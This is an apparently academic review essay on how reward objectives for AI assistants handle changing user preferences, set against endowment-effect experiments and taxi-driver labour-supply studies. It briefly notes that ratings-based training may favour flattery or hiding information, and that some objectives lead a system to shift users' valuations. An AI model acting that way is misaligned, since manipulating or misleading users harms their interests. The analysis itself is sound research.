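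Existing training methods resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Developers often train language models on ratings that people give after reading a whole response, which is similar to final reward and may favour flattery or hiding information. If we count the whole response as a single step, the same training looks more like myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues make several simplifying assumptions to draw these parallels, so the parallels can help identify which incentives to look for in a product, but they don't show that the product has those incentives.

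### A free trial of a mug

The running example shows how the choice of objective matters in an ordinary sale. A shopper would pay $5 for the mug, and the shop charges $7. If her AI assistant does nothing, she doesn't buy it. But the assistant could arrange a free trial. After a week with the mug, losing it would feel like losing $10, so she pays the $7 to keep it. Assume for now that the week of use is worth nothing in itself. The purchase then scores 10 − 7 = +3 by her valuation after the trial, but 5 − 7 = −2 by her initial valuation. Without a trial, the score is 0 by both valuations.

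| Objective | Trial | No trial | Does the assistant offer the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Final reward | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Initial reward | −2 | 0 | No |
| Natural shifts reward | −2 | 0 | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | Not allowed | 0 | No |
| Myopic reward | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| Privileged reward, initial valuation | −2 | 0 | No |
| Privileged reward, owner's valuation | 3 | 0 | Yes |
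| ParetoUD | −2 and 3 | 0 and 0 | No |

If the week of use is instead worth $2.50 to her under either valuation, the trial scores +0.50 under her initial valuation and +5.50 under her later one. Every objective then ranks the trial above inaction except constrained real-time reward, which still rules it out because the trial changes her valuation. ParetoUD, the other cautious objective, allows influence as long as the result scores at least as well as inaction under every valuation, so the two can give different results.

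ParetoUD closely resembles the incomplete-preference specification, but its status quo is inaction by the system, whereas the mug owner's is the object in her hand.

The bias specification is equivalent to privileged reward with the mug's plain value set at $5. Carroll and colleagues classify methods that correct for cognitive biases this way. Under this specification, the trial scores −2. If the trial has already taken place, an assistant following the specification should advise the shopper to return the mug, because returning it scores 0, even though she would say the return left her worse off. But a designer might think the $5 valuation was the mistake, because she had never used a mug this good. In that case the trial informed her, and the designer should privilege her later valuation. The numbers are the same under both interpretations, as they were for Bob and Diana.

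The enlarged-outcome specification uses one function to score whole histories. Under the earlier scoring, receiving the mug is worth 5, paying for it is worth −7, and giving it back is worth −10.

- Trial, then purchase: 5 − 7 = −2
- Trial, then return: 5 − 10 = −5
- No trial: 0

At the end of the trial, buying is better than returning by 3, but the assistant should not have offered the trial. A shopper with this function would pay up to $2 to avoid being given one. If we add 5 to every history that contains a trial, the scores become 3 for buying after the trial, 0 for returning after it, and 0 for having no trial. Her decision at the end of the week is the same, but now the trial is worth offering. The assistant could tell the two functions apart only from a choice she made before the trial, and that choice would mislead it if she failed to foresee her attachment.

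### Comparing scores across valuations

The +3 in the table comes from setting the zero of the owner's valuation at having no mug and having spent nothing. If zero is instead at holding the mug, which fits loss aversion better, then returning it scores −10 and buying it scores −7. The shopper still prefers buying by 3, so her choice at the end of the week can't show which zero is right. But the real-time total for the trial is now −7, or −2 if receiving the mug counted as a gain of 5, so an assistant that maximises real-time reward should not offer the trial.

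Carroll and colleagues give a sharper example of the same problem. Under the person's initial valuation, doing nothing is worth 5 and influencing the person is worth 0. After being influenced, the person values the same actions at 25 and 20. Doing nothing is better by 5 under both valuations, so there is no normative ambiguity. Yet over two steps, a system earns more real-time reward by influencing the person and then doing nothing (0 + 25 = 25) than by doing nothing twice (5 + 5 = 10), even though the person opposes the influence under either valuation.

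The person may be better off in the second state, as a defender of real-time reward could argue, but this claim assumes that 25 points mean the same in both states. The reward learner has no evidence for that assumption if the person makes the same choices in both. ParetoUD does not need to compare points across states, because it only ranks policies within a single valuation.

The defender might also object that the numbers in Bob's case are wrong. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should grow with the time he would spend as one, and then conversion would never be worthwhile. But the influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, and there is no obvious point at which the two should stop.

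### How far ahead the assistant plans

Under myopic reward, the agent is indifferent because the purchase comes a step after the trial. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about longer horizons for cases with two valuations, no chance events and an irreversible change from one valuation to the other. If the average real-time reward per step after the change can exceed the best average available without it by some fixed margin, then every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough.

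Shortening the horizon doesn't always help. Clickbait earns a click immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not. Some systems also have longer horizons than they appear to. For example, a shop's system might give each customer the offer with the highest predicted spending over the next month, then retrain its predictions on the results. The system chooses one offer at a time, but its predictions include whatever customers buy after their free trials. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeated retraining leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the full month if the predictions are accurate. The system would therefore learn to offer free trials even though nobody designed it to plan ahead.

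### Constraints on how preferences change

The obvious complaint about ParetoUD is that it makes the system do too little. It leads to inaction in four of the paper's five main worked examples, and Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect it to do so often in real settings. Their claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is too strong. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. All of Taylor's possible valuations rank either career above staying stuck, so ParetoUD rules out inaction and allows the system to encourage either career. Cases like Taylor's may still be rare.

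Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems will influence preferences whatever designers do, and they propose limits on that influence. Their model represents beliefs and preferences with separate variables and distinguishes the system's actions from the design of the interface around them. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole trajectory, subject to several constraints. One caps the conflict among the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another caps regret, measured by how strongly the person's final preferences favour a different, readily available trajectory over the actual one.

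Separating beliefs from preferences is relevant to the mug example because a trial might change either. But the system can observe neither directly, and a change in either could lead the shopper to pay the $7. The limit on regret has the same weakness as final reward. After buying the mug, the shopper scores the purchase at +3 and regrets nothing, so the limit allows the trial. To prevent the trial, the designer would need another constraint, such as the proposed limit on manipulation, and would then have to decide whether a free trial is manipulative.

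A person might also object to the change in valuation itself, apart from its results. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score a change from one valuation to another, so a shopper who dislikes being made attached to things can express this only by giving the trial a low score. Both papers argue from theory and constructed cases, and Carroll and colleagues leave tests with data from real people to later work.

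### Telling changed preferences from hidden ones

An assistant that sees only purchases may not be able to tell whether a valuation changed. Shoppers who accept a trial of a mug and later buy it may have liked it more than other people did from the start. Economists describe such cases with dynamic random utility models, in which each person has a hidden preference that can drift over time. Past choices don't affect this preference, but they help predict later choices because they reveal it.

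*Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, 2026) compares this with a model in which behaviour does feed back into preferences, though not through ownership. An observer can infer the distribution of hidden preferences from public behaviour, and this inferred distribution affects both what people want now and how their preferences develop. In the paper's illustration, trading reveals the mood of a financial market, and the mood then changes investors' attitudes to risky assets.

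The test for feedback separates two distributions that normally coincide. Let ν be the actual distribution of hidden preferences, and let μ be the inferred distribution that people respond to. The share of people who choose option z from menu A is

C(z; A | ν, μ) = ∫ χ(z; A, x, μ) ν(dx),

where χ equals 1 if z is the best option for someone with hidden preference x when the inferred distribution is μ, and 0 otherwise. The test changes μ while holding ν fixed. Suppose that half of a group leans towards mugs and half towards pens, and that 50% take mugs when public data show an even split. We then show the same people data implying that 80% of them lean towards mugs. If 60% now take mugs, there is feedback. Under dynamic random utility, the share has to stay at 50%.

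A further test checks for delayed effects. It varies the inferred distribution during a period, holds the distribution at the end of that period constant, and checks whether the hidden preferences people have at that point lead to different choices. Pramanik proves that no dynamic random utility model can produce a difference in either test. Conversely, if neither test ever shows a difference, some dynamic random utility model reproduces all the choices.

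These results need fairly rich data. Exact ties between options must have probability zero, or a fixed rule must break them. The menus must be varied enough that whenever a non-negligible share of people change their rankings, some choice frequency changes. Any two different distributions of hidden preferences must also give different choice frequencies on at least one menu.

The larger obstacle is that ν and μ never differ in ordinary circumstances, because the inferred distribution is by definition the correct one given the public record. A log of past purchases therefore contains no cases where they differ, and someone has to intervene to create one. Even then, a rise from 50% to 60% would not prove that tastes had changed, since people might take the popularity of mugs as a sign that they are well made.

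Pramanik also shows that feedback has no effect on current choices if it raises the utility of every option by the same amount. In the example with scores of 5 and 0 in one state and 25 and 20 in the other, for instance, both scores differ by 20 between the states. Real-time reward would lead a system to pursue the extra 20 points, although no choice between the two actions could confirm that those points exist.

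For ownership, the corresponding intervention is to hand out mugs at random. Owners and non-owners then have the same distribution of hidden preferences on average, so if they later choose differently, the reason can't be that the owners already liked mugs more. However, all four specifications would still fit that result.

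## Controlled experiments on ownership, expectations and loss

*The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) reports an early experiment of this kind with three classes at the University of Victoria. In the first class, 76 students received a coffee mug, filled in a short questionnaire, and could then swap the mug for a large bar of Swiss chocolate by holding up a piece of coloured paper. In the second class, 87 students started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. In the third, 55 students started with nothing and chose one or the other.

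Of the students who started with neither object, 56% chose the mug over the chocolate. Of those who started with a mug, 89% kept it, and of those who started with chocolate, only 10% traded it for a mug. If the classes were otherwise alike, at least 79% of these students would have kept whichever object they started with, because at most 10 of the 89 percentage points can come from students who wanted the mug regardless. Refusals like the mug-and-pen agent's are therefore common, at least under Knetsch's conditions.

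In his second experiment, Knetsch asked students for prices, because a slight reason is enough to make a student who is almost indifferent refuse a swap. At Simon Fraser University, 41 students started with two small chocolate bars and 39 started with two dollars. Those who started with the bars valued them at about $1.83 each, compared with about $0.90 for those who started with the money.

### Sellers, choosers and buyers

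Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, first ran markets in tokens that the experimenters promised to redeem for a sum that varied by student. Then they gave every other student a mug or another small good and ran markets in those under the same rules. If ownership doesn't affect value, about half of the randomly distributed goods should change hands. Over four experiments, trade in tokens reached 91% of the predicted volume, but trade in goods only 31%. A gap between buying and selling prices persisted over four or five rounds.

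Sellers were slightly richer than buyers because they had received a mug. To remove this difference, two further experiments added choosers, who owned no mug and picked either a mug or cash at each price. Choosers therefore had the same two possible outcomes as sellers.

| Median value of the mug | Simon Fraser, 77 students | British Columbia, 117 students |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | $7.12 | $7.00 |
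| Choosers | $3.12 | $3.50 |
| Buyers | $2.87 | $2.00 |

Sellers valued the mug at 2.3 times the choosers' price in one experiment and twice the choosers' price in the other, so λ = 2 is a reasonable value for mugs in the running example. The example also assumes no loss aversion over money, and under that assumption choosers and buyers would value the mug equally. Their valuations were close at Simon Fraser but not at British Columbia.

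The enlarged-outcome and preference-change specifications both fit these prices, as does the bias specification if the choosers' price is the mug's real value. The prices count somewhat against incomplete preferences. With the two valuations used earlier and Masatlioglu and Ok's tie-breaking rule, an agent that owns nothing will take the mug over any sum below $7.73, which is roughly midway between its buying and selling prices. The real choosers' price was closer to the buyers' price. Adding a third valuation equal to the plain values and giving it nearly all the weight would fix this, but then the plain values would mostly determine the prediction.

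### Training and procedure

The economist Charles Plott and the legal scholar Kathryn Zeiler suspected that the experimental procedures had produced the effect. People used to haggling may ask a high price out of habit, even when the experimenter will draw the price at random and stating their true value is the best strategy. *The Endowment Effect* (Ericson and Fuster, 2013) reviews experiments in which Plott and Zeiler gave people paid practice at pricing lottery tickets and kept their answers anonymous. Among 74 people in three experiments, the gap for mugs disappeared, and buyers offered slightly more than sellers asked. Plott and Zeiler also answered the argument from tokens. Using procedures like those of Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, they found a gap for mugs but none for tokens, so trading tokens well doesn't prove that someone understands how to price a mug.

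Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, studied swaps, which involve no price for subjects to misunderstand. A student who receives a mug may infer that it is the better object or think it rude to return a gift. When the experimenters explained that the objects had been assigned at random, stopped stressing ownership and collected choices on a private form, most or all of the reluctance to swap disappeared.

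An effect that training removes looks like an error, which favours the bias specification, but Plott and Zeiler's explanations don't all involve the same kind of error. A haggler who misstates a price has ordinary values but reports them inaccurately. A student who keeps the mug because the experimenter seemed to recommend it has drawn a reasonable inference from poor information. Neither is exaggerating a loss, so a program that corrected their choices by halving the weight on losses would infer the wrong values for both.

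Later experiments also make it doubtful that training removed the gap. As Ericson and Fuster recount, Isoni and colleagues randomly assigned people to the older or newer procedure and paid everyone the same fee for attending. They found no significant gap for mugs under either procedure, and suggested that buyers spend more freely when they have just received money. A gap for lottery tickets remained and did not shrink with practice. Koh and Wong, however, followed Plott and Zeiler's procedure closely but dropped the practice round, and found a gap for mugs again.

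Knetsch and Wong found no reluctance to swap under conditions close to Plott and Zeiler's. But people were very reluctant to swap an object they physically held, even when the experimenters had told them they did not yet own it. These people were not told that the objects had been assigned by chance, so some may have inferred that theirs was better. Still, the result is a warning to designers who add the endowment to an agent's state, because a record of legal ownership may omit the fact that affects the choice.

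### Experienced traders

The economist John List ran experiments at sports card shows, where some people trade for a living and others hardly trade at all. In his 2003 experiment with sports memorabilia, inexperienced traders were reluctant to swap, but this reluctance faded with experience and was absent among the most experienced traders and dealers. A year later he reported the same pattern with mugs and chocolate bars, so the effect of experience seemed to carry over to goods that dealers don't normally trade.

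People who mind losses less may be more likely to become dealers, in which case experience would not be the cause. List (2011) therefore recruited 60 people and paid half of them to trade more over six months. By the third test, the share of the paid group who swapped had risen from 10% to over 50%, while the other group's share stayed below 25%. Ericson and Fuster repeat List's caution that the paid group may have guessed what he wanted to see.

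These results favour the bias specification if trading teaches people that their reluctance was a mistake. Alternatively, dealers may expect to sell whatever they acquire, and so never count a sale as a loss. That explanation would fit an enlarged outcome that includes expectations, but it explains the results with memorabilia better than those with mugs, which card dealers have no particular plan to resell. Trading could also have changed what people value, as the preference-change specification allows.

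A much shorter experiment suggests another kind of learning. Engelmann and Hollard required half of their participants to trade in three practice rounds or lose their item. Those participants showed no reluctance to trade in the final decision, while the others, who had been free to refuse in practice, were still reluctant. Engelmann and Hollard conclude that people overestimate the risks of trading and discover this only by trading. On that account, practice corrected participants' beliefs about the exchange without changing how much they valued the goods.

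### Whether expectations set the reference point

If the reference point is what people expect to have, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model, then changing people's expectations should change their valuations even when their possessions stay the same. Ericson and Fuster tested this in two experiments published in 2011. In the first, everyone received a mug and had either a 10% or a 90% chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. When asked what they would do if allowed, 23% of those with the 10% chance chose the pen, compared with 57% of those with the 90% chance. In the second experiment, people had either an 80% or a 10% chance of getting a mug free, and then stated the least money they would take instead of it. The higher chance raised this amount by 20%, or by 30% after adjusting for how much each person valued a pen.

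With the numbers in the running example, the expected rise is easy to work out. An agent with a probability p of getting the mug counts missing it as a loss with weight p, and counts getting it as a gain with weight 1 − p. The mug's cash value is then

5 × [(1 − p) + λp].

With λ = 2, this is $5.50 at p = 0.1 and $9 at p = 0.8, a 64% rise. A rise of 20% to 30% requires λ of only about 1.3 to 1.45. If the agent also gets ordinary utility from the mug, with η = 1, the same rise requires λ of about 1.6 to 1.9.

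The two groups in each of Ericson and Fuster's experiments owned the same things, so neither preference change tied to ownership nor incomplete preferences with ownership as the status quo predicts the results. The results favour the enlarged-outcome specification, with the expectation included in the outcome, but they also fit a version of preference change in which expecting a mug is enough to raise its value.

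Expectations could also explain some of Plott and Zeiler's results. Their participants learned early that they would be able to trade, so they may never have expected to keep the mug. If so, the training moved the reference point instead of correcting a mistake, and a designer can't treat the effect's disappearance as proof that it was a bias.

Other tests of expectations have mostly gone against the theory. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, had 102 people toss a coin to assign themselves a mug or a pen, which they did not yet own. Some had a 99% chance of having to take the assigned object and a 1% chance of choosing freely, and for others the chances were reversed. People tended to choose the object the coin had assigned, but those with a 99% chance of having to take it did so no more often than those with a 1% chance. A second experiment with 434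 people found only small differences, often in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction.

Heffetz and List also describe an awkward result from an early version of Ericson and Fuster's work. When 45 people saw a coin decide their chance of being allowed to swap, 77% of those with a 10% chance kept the mug, against 44% of those with a 90% chance. When the experimenters assigned the chances out of sight to another 63 people, the figures were 38% and 71%, the reverse of the prediction. The second group may have taken the chance as a clue to the mug's value.

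In the market experiments of *Randomizing Endowments* (2014), the experimenters sometimes forced an exchange. When a forced exchange was more likely, people could count less on keeping a good, so they should have been more willing to exchange it voluntarily. The results contradicted this prediction. But *An Endowment Effect for Risk* (Sprenger, 2010) found an endowment effect for gambles of the kind that some expectations-based models predict. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) repeated 18 studies, including Ericson and Fuster's 2011 paper. Eleven of the 18 gave a significant effect in the original direction, and the repeated effects averaged 66% of the original size. That average is a reason to suspect that Ericson and Fuster's estimate of 20% to 30% is too high.

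Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, offer an explanation for the mixed record. Earlier tests relied on the assumption that everyone is loss-averse, but some people are gain-seeking, with a λ below 1, and raising their expectations should lower their valuations. In the formula above, an agent with λ = ½ values the mug at $4.75 when p is 0.1 and at $3 when p is 0.8. If a quarter of a group has λ = ½ and the rest have λ = 2, the average valuation rises by about $2.19, compared with $3.50 if everyone has λ = 2. A small experiment could easily miss the smaller rise.

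Two experiments tested the explanation by first measuring each person's attitude to gains and losses and then changing their expectations. In one, 500 students decided how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe at a series of certain and uncertain rates of pay. They then decided again, this time with an even chance of earning 20 cents a row or receiving a fixed sum regardless of their work. The fixed sum was usually $20 in one condition and usually nothing in the other. A loss-averse student should work more when expecting $20, to avoid falling short of it. The other experiment, with 1,024 people, used exchanges of goods.

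About three-quarters of the people in each experiment were loss-averse and a quarter gain-seeking. People with a higher λ responded more strongly to expectations. In one experiment, gain-seeking people responded in the opposite direction to loss-averse people, as the theory predicts, but in the other they responded in the same direction, though less strongly. Some of the exchange data had already appeared in Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020), *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

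This is the best evidence so far that expectations affect the reference point, and it makes a null average much less damaging to the theory. It doesn't easily explain the reversal among the 63 people, though, unless that group happened to be mostly gain-seeking. Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that expectations don't explain all the behaviour they observed, and mention the status quo and limited attention as other possible influences. A designer who follows them would need a separate λ for each person, and possibly more than one reference point.

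### How large λ is

Economists also disagree about the average loss-aversion coefficient, λ. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) lists three estimates. Brown and colleagues combined 150 studies and got 1.96. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart used 17 studies and got 1.31. Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' data using only lotteries with equal-sized gains and losses in no particular order, and got 1.07, which is not significantly different from 1.

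The choice of tasks matters because people adapt to the options they see. An experiment might offer a series of coin tosses that each win $6 on heads and lose some amount on tails. A common way to estimate λ is to divide $6 by the largest loss the person accepts and by the smallest loss they refuse, then average the two ratios. A person with no settled view might accept the first half of any ordered list and refuse the rest. If the losses run from $1 to $6, this person accepts a loss of $3 and refuses $4, so the estimate is 1.75. If the losses run from $1 to $12, the person accepts $6 and refuses $7, so the estimate is 0.93.

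Unequal ranges of gains and losses can have a similar effect without an ordered list. If gains go up to $12 and losses only up to $6, a person may judge each amount relative to the range of gains or losses it belongs to. A $3 loss then feels as big as a $6 gain, and the experimenter records a λ of 2. Using equal ranges and presenting the gambles in random order removes both problems, which is a good reason to prefer Yechiam and Zeif's figure as an estimate for such gambles. The larger figures may still predict behaviour better in settings where gains are larger than losses.

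In the running example, the choice of estimate decides whether there is any puzzle to explain.

| λ | Selling price of the mug | Score for swapping mug for pen | Score for swapping pen for mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | $9.80 | −3.80 | −6.76 |
| 1.31 | $6.55 | −0.55 | −2.86 |
| 1.07 | $5.35 | +0.65 | −1.42 |

The agent refuses both swaps only if λ is above 1.2. If λ is 1.07, it chooses the pen whether it starts with the mug or the pen, so ranking the pen above the mug explains both choices.

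However, these estimates come from gambles over money, and λ can differ between money and goods, as it does in the running example. A λ near 1 for money would therefore not contradict the finding that sellers asked twice the choosers' price for a mug. It would mean that a designer can't apply a λ measured with coin tosses to someone's belongings. It would also make it more plausible that something other than a general dislike of losses raises an owner's price.

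The average also depends on who takes part. Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite a study by Chapman and colleagues in which up to 59% of the general population showed gain-seeking behavior, compared with about a quarter of student samples. Gain-seeking agents (λ below 1) are open to money pumps, so traders could exploit a large share of the public if people remain gain-seeking in repeated trades.

### Changed values or changed circumstances

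That other influence might be that owning a mug makes people like mugs more. One way to test this is to ask owners how much they would pay for a second, identical mug. If ownership raises the value of any such mug from $5 to $10, an owner should pay up to $10 for another, ignoring the fact that most people need only one. If the owner merely dislikes losing the first mug, the second is an ordinary gain and worth $5.

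Experiments with second mugs give mixed evidence on whether owning a mug changes people's preferences. Ericson and Fuster report that Morewedge and colleagues found owners willing to pay more for a second mug than other people would pay for their first, which fits a change in preferences. But the owners might have taken the free mug as a sign of quality. In Ericson and Fuster's own experiment, people with a high chance of getting one mug valued a second no more than people with a low chance did.

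Time may explain part of the disagreement. Strahilevitz and Loewenstein found no sign that tastes had changed after a few minutes of ownership, but some sign after about an hour. The endowment effect also grew with the length of ownership. Because it appears at once and strengthens later, it could begin as loss aversion and become a change in preferences. The later increase would also fit Stigler and Becker's account of growing skill.

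Attention is another possible cause of the endowment effect. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed that sellers first think of reasons to keep the object, while buyers first think of reasons to keep their money. When they told people to consider the reasons in the opposite order, the effect disappeared. This fits Dietrich and List's model of salient properties. It also lends some support to the bias specification, since the order in which someone thinks of reasons seems a poor basis for valuing a mug.

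Loewenstein and Adler found that people who don't own an object underestimate how much they will value it once they do. This weakens the earlier test in which an agent can pay on Monday to force Wednesday's swap, because the test works only if the agent foresees its attachment to the mug.

Random assignment shows that ownership, or an expectation, caused people to choose differently, but not whether their values changed or the same values led to different choices in new circumstances. Even an owner who pays $10 for a second mug might have acquired a taste for mugs, or might always have wanted a matching pair and had no use for a single mug. An experimenter could test for the matching pair by offering a mug in another colour, but someone could then describe the outcomes in still finer detail, and the experimenter would need a rule like Broome's to decide when to stop.

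## Field data on taxi drivers, and what choice records can refute

Economists cannot assign goods at random outside the laboratory, so they have looked for ordinary settings in which a reference point would affect what people do. They have studied New York taxi drivers the most, because many of them choose their own hours. *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (Camerer, Babcock and colleagues, 1997) compared hours with hourly earnings in three samples. Hourly earnings were correlated within a day but not between days, so a driver who wanted the most money for the least driving should have worked longer on days when hourly earnings were high. In two of the samples, drivers worked significantly less on those days. Among inexperienced drivers, the elasticity averaged about −1, which means they worked roughly 10% fewer hours on a day when hourly earnings were 10% higher.

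### Daily targets

Drivers who go home on reaching a fixed sum would have an elasticity of −1. With a target of $160, a driver works 10 hours on a day that pays $16 an hour and 6.4 hours on a day that pays $25, earning $320 for 16.4 hours. Splitting those hours equally between the two days would earn $336.20, and working more of them on the $25 day would earn even more.

Camerer and colleagues suggested that drivers take one day at a time, setting a loose income target and quitting once they reach it. Treating each day separately is an example of what economists call narrow bracketing, which means judging a decision without considering others it could be traded off against. The standard theory can also produce shorter hours on good days, but only if one good day makes a driver feel rich enough to take much more time off. That is hard to believe because a day's takings are a tiny part of lifetime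 income.

### Expectations as the reference point

A fixed target has an odd consequence. If fares rose permanently, drivers would work less for good. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, avoid this by letting the target follow what the driver expects. A person's utility is

u(c | r) = m(c) + n(c | r),

where c is what she gets and r is what she recently expected to get. Consumption utility, m, is the ordinary kind. Gain–loss utility, n, compares c with r good by good, and in the simplest version it multiplies each gain in consumption utility by η and each loss by ηλ. If she was unsure what to expect, she compares the outcome with every possibility and averages the results. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 therefore feels a loss.

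Since expectations depend partly on plans, the model needs a rule for which plans a person can hold. A personal equilibrium is a plan that a person would still want to carry out once she expects to. For example, suppose a mug is worth $5 in consumption utility, η = 1, λ = 3, and losses of money are weighted the same as losses of mugs. A shopper who expects to buy the mug will pay up to $10, because going home without it would be a loss. A shopper who expects not to buy it will pay at most $2.50, because the payment would be a loss. At any price between $2.50 and $10, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria. The preferred personal equilibrium is the one with the highest expected utility beforehand, which here means buying whenever the price is below $5.

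That cut-off is the mug's plain value. When a person foresees everything, the outcome equals the reference point and gain–loss utility is zero, so she ranks her plans by consumption utility alone. She can also keep to the best plan, because departing from it would lower her consumption utility and bring losses that outweigh any gains. Kőszegi and Rabin prove this for the version with a constant λ. A mug owner who knows on Monday that someone will offer a pen on Wednesday should therefore plan to swap, and then swap. The owner in the running example would refuse only if the offer surprised her or she were following a plan that was not the best available.

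Taxi drivers face surprises every day. Suppose a driver expects to earn $100 in the morning, and half a day's driving costs her effort worth $80. She thinks the afternoon is equally likely to be excellent (over $160) or dreadful (under $40), but it turns out somewhere in between. With η = 1 and λ = 3, Kőszegi and Rabin's formula gives the least she will accept to drive on:

- If the morning brings the expected $100, she needs $80.
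- If it brings only $70, she needs $70, because she has a shortfall to make up.
- If she expected $130 and got it, she still needs $80.
- If the morning goes as expected but she put the chance of an excellent afternoon at three-quarters, she needs only about $57, because she was counting on the money and on the work.

Higher earnings that she foresees therefore never send her home early, though a surprisingly good morning can.

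Kőszegi and Rabin suspect that people give gains and losses too much weight when they bracket narrowly or underestimate how quickly they will get used to a loss. An assistant that schedules a driver's hours has to take a position on whether she is making this mistake. Under the bias specification, it should urge her to stay out longer on the $25 day. Under the enlarged-outcome specification, falling short of the target on the $16 day is a real loss, and she may be right to keep driving.

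### Hidden targets and averaged targets

The economist Henry Farber collected records of 584 shifts by 21 New York drivers. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), he argued that the day's income should matter much less than hours worked in a driver's decision to stop. After he accounted for differences between drivers and for other conditions, income so far that day had no significant effect. In 2008, he estimated a model in which each driver has a hidden income target that varies from shift to shift. This model fit the data better than the standard one, and drivers were much more likely to stop once they reached the estimated target. But the targets varied so much, and his estimate of that variation was so imprecise, that he doubted they would help predict drivers' hours.

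Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, reanalysed the same data without hidden targets. They set a driver's income target for a Friday, for example, at that driver's average earnings on earlier Fridays. Farber had kept the average target the same on every day of the week, although drivers earned more from Thursday to Sunday. Following Kőszegi and Rabin, Crawford and Meng also gave drivers a target for hours, so that working longer than expected counts as a loss.

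When a driver has targets for both income and hours, the second one she reaches can be the one that matters. Suppose she expects to earn $160 in 8 hours, and her effort costs the equivalent of $15 an hour. Suppose also that a dollar below her income target, or an hour beyond her hours target, counts twice as much as one on the other side. The hourly earnings she needs to keep driving then rise in steps as she passes each target.

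| Targets passed so far | Hourly earnings needed |
|---|---|
| Neither | $7.50 |
| One | $15 |
| Both | $30 |

When she earns $16 an hour, she has only $128 after 8 hours. She carries on because $16 is more than $15, and stops at 10 hours, when she reaches $160. When she earns $25 an hour, she reaches $160 after 6.4 hours and carries on until 8. Her hours therefore fall as hourly earnings rise towards the expected $20, then stay flat. Crawford and Meng's estimates show the same pattern. With targets of $160 and 7.8 hours, their driver stops after 9.6 hours at $16.70 an hour, after 8.3 hours at $19.40, and after 7.8 hours at $21.30 or $25.30.

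If drivers behave like this, when they stop should depend on hours worked on good days and on income on bad days. Crawford and Meng split the shifts by whether drivers earned more or less than expected in the first hour. After a good first hour, each further hour raised the probability of stopping by 2.8 percentage points, and income had no significant effect. After a bad first hour, each further $100 of income raised the probability by 3.7 percentage points, and hours had no significant effect.

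The estimates support only half of this apparent reversal. The effect of hours differs, at 2.8 points after a good first hour and 0.5 after a bad one. But the estimated effect of $100 was 3.5 points after a good first hour, almost the same as after a bad one, and it missed significance because it was less precise.

The estimates also depend heavily on how researchers model the targets. In Crawford and Meng's main version, being on the losing side of a target multiplies the weight on hours by 2.3 and the weight on income by 1.5. When they ignored the day of the week, as Farber had, the multipliers shrank to 1.19 and 1.11, which on their own would suggest that the drivers were barely loss-averse.

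Larger datasets have not ended the dispute. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, used records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013, where earlier work had relied on small samples. Farber found that drivers tended to work more when earnings were higher, whether or not they could have foreseen the rise. Only about an eighth of the variation in wages was unforeseen, so gain–loss utility would have little effect even if Kőszegi and Rabin were right.

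Thakral and Tô, in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021), found that earnings from the latest hour made a driver more likely to stop after 8.5 hours, while earnings from the first four hours made little or no difference. A single daily earnings target can't easily explain this, because a dollar counts equally toward it whenever the driver earns it. They propose a reference point that adjusts during the shift, so that by late afternoon the driver has got used to unusually high morning earnings.

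### How a model can fit any record of choices

By this stage, economists had used fixed targets, hidden targets, weekday averages and targets that adapt by the hour. Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, ask what data could refute any model of this kind, without assuming an exact formula for utility. Their two main results, in the version of July 2026, show that reference-dependent models are testable only under two conditions.

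The standard model is testable. A driver's hourly wage determines which combinations of earnings and leisure she can have that day, and the model requires her choices across days to satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP).

If nobody can predict the reference points from the data, a reference-dependent model can fit any record of purchases (Proposition 1). The proof assumes that each day's reference point was what the agent bought that day, and then makes every departure from it unattractive. Suppose that over the whole record the price of mugs ranges from $4 to $8 and the price of pens from $5 to $10. Let the agent value each extra good at its lowest price and each lost good at its highest. On a day when both cost $6, swapping a mug for a pen gains 5 and loses 8, and swapping a pen for a mug gains 4 and loses 10. The agent would therefore keep whatever it bought that day, and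 the same holds for every other day in the record.

The utility function in this proof is continuous, increases with the amount of any good, and has a constant weight on losses. Only its reference points look contrived. Blow and Crawford suggest that Farber's hidden targets may have been so unstable because choices restrict them so little.

Even if we know the reference points exactly, as Proposition 2 assumes, the model can fit any record unless choices made from the same reference point contradict each other. This is because, without further restrictions, each reference point can have its own utility function, unrelated to the others. Weekday averages change slightly after every shift, so almost every choice is the only one made from its reference point, which leaves almost nothing to test. One could object that a driver's preferences wouldn't change completely when her target moves from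 $160 to $161, as the utility functions in the proof may. Blow and Crawford haven't worked out how much more testable the model would be if such jumps were ruled out.

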